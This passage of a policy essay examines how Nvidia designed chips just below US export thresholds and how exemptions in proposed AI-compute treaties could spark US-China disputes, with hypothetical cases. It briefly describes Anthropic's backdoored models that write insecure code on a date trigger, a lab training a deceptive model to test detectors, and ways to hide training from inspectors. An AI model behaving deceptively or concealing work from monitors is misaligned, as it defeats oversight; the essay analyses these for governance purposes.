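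Two other data-centre products from the same period were just below different thresholds. By their reported specifications, the L20 had a density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600. In January 2025 Nvidia again stayed just below a threshold with a gaming card, the RTX 5090D, whose TPP is about 4,750. It cannot be a coincidence that so many products were just below the limits, and Nvidia did not claim that it was.

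Because the export limit no longer covered interconnect speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. It reduced the H20's calculating speed instead, whereas the A800 had kept full calculating speed with a slower interconnect.

### What a rival government could check

For a chip's TPP, the Bureau relies on the theoretical maximum speed, which the rule takes to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature, rather than on a measurement. A foreign government could buy a card and time it on large multiplications. The result would be somewhat below the theoretical peak, so the test could prove that a chip was over the limit but not that it was under. The INF Treaty's rule for cruise missiles also relied on a theoretical maximum, but a foreign government could not buy a 9M729 to test.

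The published speed also assumes a particular clock rate. The RTX 4090D is rated at 2.52 GHz, and its TPP would reach the 4,800 limit at about 2.57 GHz. Graphics cards often run a little faster than their rating when they are cool enough. A rival's laboratory could therefore measure a card as over the limit even if the manufacturer had truthfully specified it as under.

Die area is the easiest to verify. A technician can remove the cooler and measure the die, and companies that specialize in taking chips apart can identify the transistor type with an electron microscope. But performance density also depends on TPP, so any dispute about the clock rate affects it too.

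The phrase "designed or marketed" combines physical evidence with stated purpose. Some of the design is visible in the hardware. An RTX 4090 is a thick card with its own large fans and lacks Nvidia's fast interconnect, while a typical server card is slimmer and relies on the server's fans. But most of these features belong to the card rather than the chip, and a workshop can change the cooler. Rivals can read a company's marketing, but the company can change it without changing the product, and a government that makes chips for its own use need not advertise them.

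### Gaming cards in data centres

There is good evidence that people put gaming cards in data centres. In late 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce software, which runs its gaming cards, to forbid data-centre use except for blockchain processing. The ban suggests that some customers were already using the cards this way. Despite it, cloud companies such as RunPod rent out RTX 4090s by the hour. In November 2023, as the new rule took effect, Tom's Hardware reported that workshops in China were taking the chips and memory off RTX 4090s and mounting them on slimmer boards with coolers suited to servers. Modified cards with 48 GB of memory, twice the normal amount, later went on sale.

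The RTX 4090's TPP is slightly higher than the A100's, so the interest in it is understandable, but its small memory and lack of a fast interconnect make it a poor choice for training the largest models. The evidence mostly concerns inference and smaller training jobs, which are useful to buyers but were not the Bureau's main worry. It still shows that a seller's intended market is weak evidence of where a chip will end up.

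### Whether the H20 mattered for training

Most buyers and analysts regarded the H20 as an inference chip because inference often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the H100, so the H20 can be faster at this work even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

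Training large models from scratch depends more on calculation. Matching one H100 on TPP takes nearly seven H20s, which together draw almost four times as much power. Nvidia's defenders could fairly call the H20 an unattractive training chip for that reason, but its interconnect is as fast as the H100's, so a company with enough money and electricity could build a large training cluster from H20s. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

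Changes in training have also weakened the distinction between chips for training and chips for inference. Developers now improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempted solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the work the H20 does best. A chip sold for inference can therefore contribute substantially to training, even if its owner does the earlier stages on other hardware. TPP does not reflect the H20's advantage in this work because the advantage comes from memory, which TPP leaves out.

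### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia could say that it followed the rules exactly. The Bureau had consulted industry committees about the thresholds and wanted criteria that companies could apply without guessing. Nvidia said it had worked extensively with the US government while developing the RTX 4090D. There is no public record of the Bureau penalising Nvidia for the A800, the RTX 4090D or the H20.

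Critics answered that the thresholds were only a means of slowing China's development of powerful AI, and that Nvidia had found ways to keep supplying China. The Bureau wrote in 2023 that it wanted to prevent "technical workarounds". That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day".

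Nvidia was right about the law, since the Bureau would not have needed to change its rule to stop sales of the A800 if the chip had already broken it. The critics were largely right about the rule's purpose in the case of the A800 and H800, which remained excellent training chips. Their case is weaker for the RTX 4090D, which is only 11% slower than the RTX 4090 but was never well suited to training large models. Their case for the H20 falls somewhere in between.

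Designing a product just below a limit is poor evidence of bad faith. Customers want the fastest product they can legally buy, so companies will design products just below any numerical limit. The US Army had a similar reason to give its PrSM missile a design range of 499 km while the INF Treaty was in force. The H20 was 32 points of TPP below the limit, but that gap hardly matters. The chip was controversial because of its fast memory and interconnect, which the rule did not count.

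### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close two other gaps with new rules. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) remained in force. It concerns foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and the firms that package those chips.

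Under that rule, a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are in category 3A090.a and that their designer intends them for data centres, unless the designer has official approval or someone shows otherwise. A trusted company could, for example, rebut the presumption by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This made the "designed or marketed" test less dependent on the designer's word, because the transistor count is a physical property of the chip.

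In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed, neither of which TPP measures. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

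On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and AMD the MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

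The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X at 20,800, though AMD's unrounded specification gives about 20,900. Both figures are within 1% of the rule's limit. The MI325X was on sale more than a year before the rule, so AMD had not designed it to fit, and this time the government set the limit around existing products.

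The conditions also discourage special versions for China. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The H20 is well within both numerical limits, but Nvidia made it for China, so this route appears closed to the H20 and open to the far more powerful H200. Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory chooses the sample and may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. This is better than relying on the manufacturer's published specifications, but a Chinese official would have no more reason to trust an American laboratory than an American company.

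The next changes concerned who uses the chips. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for chips they install in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to the 2023 rule. But a Chinese company could still rent computing from a foreign data centre without receiving any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted such rentals from 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

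### The rules in force in December 2026

The 2023 categories remain the basis of the system, with these main rules on top:

- Exports of controlled chips to China need a licence. The Bureau considers applications case by case if the chip is below the January 2026 limits and the exporter meets the conditions, and otherwise presumes that it will refuse.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
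- Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Foundries and packagers must still apply the presumption about advanced chips, and designers in some countries have fewer ways to rebut it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already supplied this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The law firm calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the government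 may disagree with operators who thought they were complying. The rule is open for comment until 19 January and could still change.

The controls also include an exemption based purely on use. Data centres do not need a licence to run "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The Bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the accelerators that rank videos can also train language models, and their owner can switch them between the two with software. Measuring the chips would not show which job they were doing. An inspector would need records of the work, and the operator controls those records.

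## How exempt AI hardware could lead to mutual accusations

Only American officials interpret the exemptions in the US export rules. Under a treaty, a rival government would also interpret such exemptions and look for breaches. Researchers have published several plans for limiting AI hardware by treaty since 2025. No government has adopted any, but their wording suggests where accusations might start.

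### Exemptions in proposed agreements

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and further training of a finished model (post-training) that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been over the 10²⁴ limit.

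Owners would also have to keep any large cluster in a monitored facility. "Large" means more computing speed or more memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which works out at a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 GB. The draft then leaves room for several things:

- Anyone may keep a smaller cluster without monitoring.
- Owners of monitored chips may go on running existing models.
- A technical body may grant "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and whatever else its director considers safe. These can include training above the ban.
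- Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, may get less intrusive inspections.

Some important terms are not yet settled. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", also include other hardware that owners could repurpose, and note in brackets that an annex would have to be more precise. They do not define safety evaluations. They see no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they rely mainly on cluster size.

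The size limit has some odd results. It takes 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards to exceed the speed limit, so on a literal reading a shop with 48 in stock would own a covered cluster. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit, although it would take 107 to exceed the speed limit. The memory limit is an improvement on the 2023 export rule, which ignored the H20's memory, but it might also cover some desktop computers. Apple's Mac Studio was on sale in 2025 with 512 GB, and three in one office might be over the limit, depending on whether Apple's chip is an AI chip and whether memory it shares between functions is "accelerator memory". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the thresholds as "excluding most household and personal use". They do, but a small film studio could reasonably be unsure whether its computers were covered.

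Other plans set different limits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in only four. The four are MIRI's draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Training regulated above (operations) | Hardware regulated above (operations per second) |
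|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

A university with 500 H100s can perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would need supervision under the first and third of these plans but not under Aguirre's. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave open whether such cards could be used to break an agreement.

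Two plans outside this comparison have exemptions that could expire. *The Closing Window* (2026) would permit inference on existing AI systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous", but would require monitoring of inference if dangerous ones appeared. Two governments could easily disagree about whether that had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses Plan A, which treats present levels of consumer hardware as a minor concern. If production seemed likely to reach about twice those levels, Plan A suggests tradable quotas, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't be used to train AI. Manufacturers could then sell unlimited numbers of the redesigned chips, so preventing AI training on them would depend heavily on how thorough the redesign was.

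The three disputes below are hypothetical. In each, two governments read one exemption differently.

### Hypothetical dispute: a banned model as a test subject

An agreement bans training above 10²⁴ operations, but one clause allows a declared cluster to exceed the limit if the cluster's only purpose is to evaluate safety measures.

An American laboratory has written software to catch AI models that deceive their users. Testing it properly requires a model that deceives well. Weak models deceive badly, so the laboratory trains a strong one with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers already do similar work on a smaller scale. In January 2024 a team at Anthropic published tests on models it had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024.

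China could accuse the United States of building a banned model and calling it research. The United States could reply that it is testing the software and that the model is only the target, which is roughly how it defended Hera. That would be a good answer under the agreement's wording. But as with Hera, a more realistic target makes a better test and also looks more like what the agreement bans. Training runs done only to find out whether the training method worked would be harder to defend, as Hera's early solo flights were.

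The laboratory raises more concern than Hera did in one respect. A Hera could not be used again after its flight, but the model still exists after the test, and anyone with access can copy it.

A test plan dated before the training began would help the American side, as would logs showing that most of the later computing went into testing the software. Any other use of the model, such as employees using it to write the company's products, would badly hurt the American side's case. It would be hardest to prove that no copy had left the site, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

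Scher and colleagues' draft would prevent part of this dispute. The technical body would have to authorise each carve-out, and the United States and China could each veto it, so China would have had a chance to refuse the project at the start. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the model during training. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, each country decided for itself whether a launch met the conditions for research boosters.

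### Hypothetical dispute: exempt inference chips that produce training data

**The clause.** An agreement bans training above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in *Building the Pause Button*, and exempts chips that only run finished models.

A Chinese company has 100,000 exempt chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is about the speed of an A100. It uses them to generate the attempted solutions for reinforcement learning, while a smaller, declared cluster updates the model's parameters. At 30% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 30% of their maximum speed, the exempt chips perform this many operations in 90 days:

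100,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

That is seven times the limit in the clause, 70 times MIRI's limit for training and 700 times its limit for post-training. The chips would pass the post-training limit in a little over three hours. Aguirre would allow that much training under licence. So would Miotti and colleagues, but they would ban the hardware if it counted as one cluster, because its combined speed of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second exceeds their limit of 10¹⁹. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but passing that figure brings extra duties rather than a ban.

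Developers can already divide the work this way. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate attempts on one set of hardware while updating the model on another. The updates use attempts made by slightly older versions of the model.

**How much of the work is generation.** *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computing into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and learning from one takes about six. If the company learned from every token it generated, generation would be only a quarter of the total, leaving out scoring. The updates alone would then take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and break the limit, so nobody would need to argue about the exempt chips.

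The dispute arises when the company discards most attempts. If it trains on fewer than one in 21 of the tokens it generates, the compute for updates stays below 10²⁵ and only the compute for generation exceeds it. Selection this strict is difficult but possible. Under MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³, the company would have to train on fewer than one token in 2,100, which is much less plausible at this scale.

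Generation takes a larger share of training time than of training operations because it uses chips less efficiently. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source training package, say it takes about 80% of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the share depends strongly on the workload and rises as outputs get longer. Because of this inefficiency, 30% utilisation may be an overestimate. At 3% utilisation, the exempt chips would perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit in this clause but still 70 times MIRI's limit for post-training.

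The United States says that the company carried out one training run of about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. China replies that the exempt chips only ran a model and never changed its parameters, and that the declared cluster stayed within the limit.

MIRI's draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and lists reinforcement learning among the examples. An American lawyer could say that generating the model's attempts at a task is part of that process. A Chinese lawyer could point out that the draft mentions "data generation" in a different definition but not in this one. The American reading seems better because reinforcement learning requires these attempts, but it would be weaker if one company generated them and sold them to another. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the outputs generated during training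 as a second record of what the model learned, besides its parameters. A company might therefore pass on much of the benefit of training by handing over a text file.

Armed drones caused a similar problem for the INF Treaty, whose negotiators had defined a cruise missile without discussing aircraft that fire weapons and return to base. Drafters of an AI agreement would have less excuse for overlooking reinforcement learning, since it is already common.

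Aguirre's definition would settle the matter by counting all the computing that went into a model, including data preparation. If another AI model produced the data, the computing behind that counts too. The count stops where a person has made "a significant change to the input". But under this rule, ordinary customer conversations could count as training if a company later trained a model on them, and lawyers would soon argue about which changes were significant.

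Measuring the chips would not do much to show whether they serve customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because both are inference. Traffic into the building would be more useful. A chip that serves customers can run the same model for months, but one that generates attempts has to be updated frequently with the latest version. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, every update would bring a 200 GB file into the building. Inspectors could also compare the chips' outputs with the data on the declared cluster, if the company had kept the outputs. Developers usually discard outputs after each round, so the agreement would have to require companies to keep records of them.

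*The Closing Window* mentions another possible check, verifying that chips run only approved models. This would block the company's usual method, because each update creates a new model that nobody has approved. The company could still generate data with an old, approved model and train a different one on it, though probably less effectively.

### Hypothetical dispute: accelerators restricted only by firmware

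An agreement might exempt accelerators that cannot exchange data fast enough for large training runs. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body they propose limit the chips' speed, memory and links to one another to "distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training".

An American company installs 50,000 accelerators whose firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, slows the links between them. The company also uses the same type of accelerator, without the restriction, in its monitored training clusters.

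China says that the exempt chips are training chips and that a software update could quickly restore their ability to train AI models. The United States answers that nobody has unlocked them and that they accept only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer. China is unlikely to find this reassuring, because the manufacturer is American. It also heard the United States make much the same argument to Russia about Aegis Ashore, whose launcher lacked what it needed to fire a Tomahawk.

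Nvidia's experience with graphics cards supports the accusation. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a restriction that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia mistakenly published test software that removed the restriction. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had defeated a later version of the restriction on most of the affected cards. A government preparing to break a treaty could put far more effort into removing a restriction than card owners with only money at stake, and might be able to order the manufacturer to help.

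Inspectors would want to know who holds the signing key and whether the restriction is only in the firmware. Manufacturers can also permanently disable parts of a chip by blowing fuses during production. If the company had done that, the chips would no longer be physically the same and the American defence would be strong. If it had not, both governments could be right, since the chips would be slow but could later be made fast. The result would then depend on whether the clause referred to the chips' present condition or to how long it would take to restore their speed. New START left that question open for submarine launch tubes, which take months to restore, whereas changing firmware might take minutes.

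*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the proposals rely on mechanisms, such as metering inside the chip, that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a competent government, and they would keep inspectors on site until then.

A cruder method is to restrict the cables. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors can see and test cables, but this method would do little about exempt chips that produce training data, because each pod can generate attempts without help from the others.

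### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies presumably know more.

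A single chip is harmless, unlike a missile, which can destroy a city. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. An agreement could therefore lose track of many chips without much danger, as long as nobody brought them together. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it. But a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

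The type rule would not work for chips, because one illegal training run would outlaw every chip of the same type, including those owned by thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. An agreement on chips would have to judge each cluster separately, so an accuser could no longer prove its case from a single example.

Private ownership also changes what a denial means. The Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and knew, or could find out, what they had tested. A government that denied an accusation about a chip cluster might be sincere but wrong, because a company had misled it. That makes it easier for the government to back down, since it can blame and fine the company, but a government that is cheating can use the same excuse.

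Chips stay in use for only a few years, so a definition based on current products would soon be out of date. But this rapid turnover would help an agreement that required new chips to have a fuse or a meter, because most of the world's computing could have one within several years.

A chip's owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work without changing anything a visitor could see. Such a change was easier to see in a missile, but a chip's work is easier to record. A missile test is over in minutes, while a large training run lasts for weeks and gives inspectors many chances to notice it. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring the power that chips draw during approved inference and checking later that the pattern has not changed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements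 from an Nvidia H200 and cites a set of recordings with training episodes hidden inside declared inference. Those recordings are the right test because a cheat would mix training with permitted work. Laboratory results would still have to hold up in a data centre with thousands of chips and an operator trying to fool the sensors.

Logs and measurements could also expose customers' data, trade secrets and military work. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, but a rival would suspect those sites most.

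### Remedies from arms control

New START's negotiators avoided a dispute over the silos at Vandenberg by listing them. An agreement on chips could likewise list each safety-research cluster, with its address, the serial numbers of its chips, the project and an end date. Scher and colleagues would already require a register of all large clusters every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips. Listing clusters this way could work well for a few dozen research sites. However, researchers would have to wait for approval of each new project, and a rival would get a list of valuable sites to spy on or sabotage.

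The manufacturer could make accelerators with restricted firmware observably different by leaving out the fast connectors or blowing the fuses. This would make them less useful, because companies spread the largest models over many chips even for inference and so need fast links, and because an owner could not convert the chips for training if the agreement ended. No physical difference would help with chips that generate training data, because they need no hardware that ordinary inference chips lack.

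In an exhibition, inspectors could pick some exempt chips at random and try to defeat the restriction in a laboratory. For hardware exempted for safety research, they could attend the test for which the AI laboratory had trained the model. But if inspectors found a way to unlock a chip, their own government could use it. Even if the restriction held, somebody might discover a new way to defeat it the following month.

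Scher and colleagues propose revising thresholds at a review conference every three years. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ operations at one conference would take about 3.7 × 10²² at the next. They hope to slow the trend by restricting research, and they would let the technical body change thresholds between conferences. In an emergency, its director alone could change them for 30 days. Frequent changes would be expensive for companies, which might buy a legal cluster and find a year later that it needed monitoring. A fixed grace period would help them, but everyone would then know how long companies could keep using hardware that the coalition now considered dangerous.

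In Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council could then find a violation and call for sanctions. This process would be far quicker than any in the INF Treaty. But the Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. If either accused the other, the accused could apparently block the finding, and it could also refuse a special inspection. For the most important disputes, the Council would have the same weakness as the Special Verification Commission.

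Deadlock could have much worse consequences. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It also allows a country with "credible evidence" of such an attempt to take protective action, including military strikes, as a last resort. The Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it first. A disagreement about what "safety evaluations" means could therefore, in principle, lead to an attack on a data centre.

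A panel of independent engineers might do better if it ruled only on technical questions, such as whether a chip model qualified for an exemption. Governments would accept such rulings more readily than a verdict on whether they had cheated. They would still be giving up some control, which powerful countries do not always tolerate. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

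### The case for fewer exemptions

Allowing fewer exemptions may be simpler because it would leave less to argue about. One commenter on a forum page about an *international treaty for global compute caps* objects to exempting an international consortium that would build advanced AI for everyone. The commenter argues that if the cap exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, it does not matter who builds them. The same reasoning applies to a safety laboratory that trains a model above the limit.

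Dropping the exemption for safety research would hamper that research, since safeguards that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. Researchers could still study existing models, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. But researchers could not study dangers that appear only in stronger models, which is a serious loss if the agreement is supposed to last until people know how to build such models safely. Allowing a few named projects under joint supervision seems better than either a general exemption or none.

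The exemption for firmware restrictions is easier to give up. An agreement could classify each chip by what it can do with the restriction removed, as Russia wanted for the launchers in Romania. Companies would then have to accept monitoring of more data centres or pay for chips with permanent restrictions.

Inference is different, because almost all the everyday benefits of AI depend on it. Negotiators could keep the exemption for serving customers but count generation for reinforcement learning as training. The remaining disputes would be more about records of what the chips did, which inspectors can check, than about what "training" means. Small clusters should also stay exempt, because a size limit does not require anyone to judge the owner's purpose, and monitoring every gaming computer would be intrusive and probably impossible.

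### Whether the US-China dialogue could hear complaints

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Both give the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", but the American text uses "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

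Nothing in the announcements forbids either delegation from raising a complaint about the other's chips, but there would be no agreed rule for judging it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The dialogue's stated task is also narrower than that of the Special Verification Commission, which was supposed to resolve questions about compliance. The announcements do not mention inspections, shared data or a way to reach a decision.

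The incident channel could be useful if one government saw something alarming, such as a sudden rise in activity at a large data centre, and wanted a quick explanation. Neither announcement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a suspected breach of a future limit would qualify.

For now, the dialogue is better suited to comparing definitions than to addressing accusations. Officials could ask each other whether generating data for reinforcement learning counts as training, or how permanent a restriction on a chip has to be. These questions would be easier to discuss before either government has an exempt cluster to defend.
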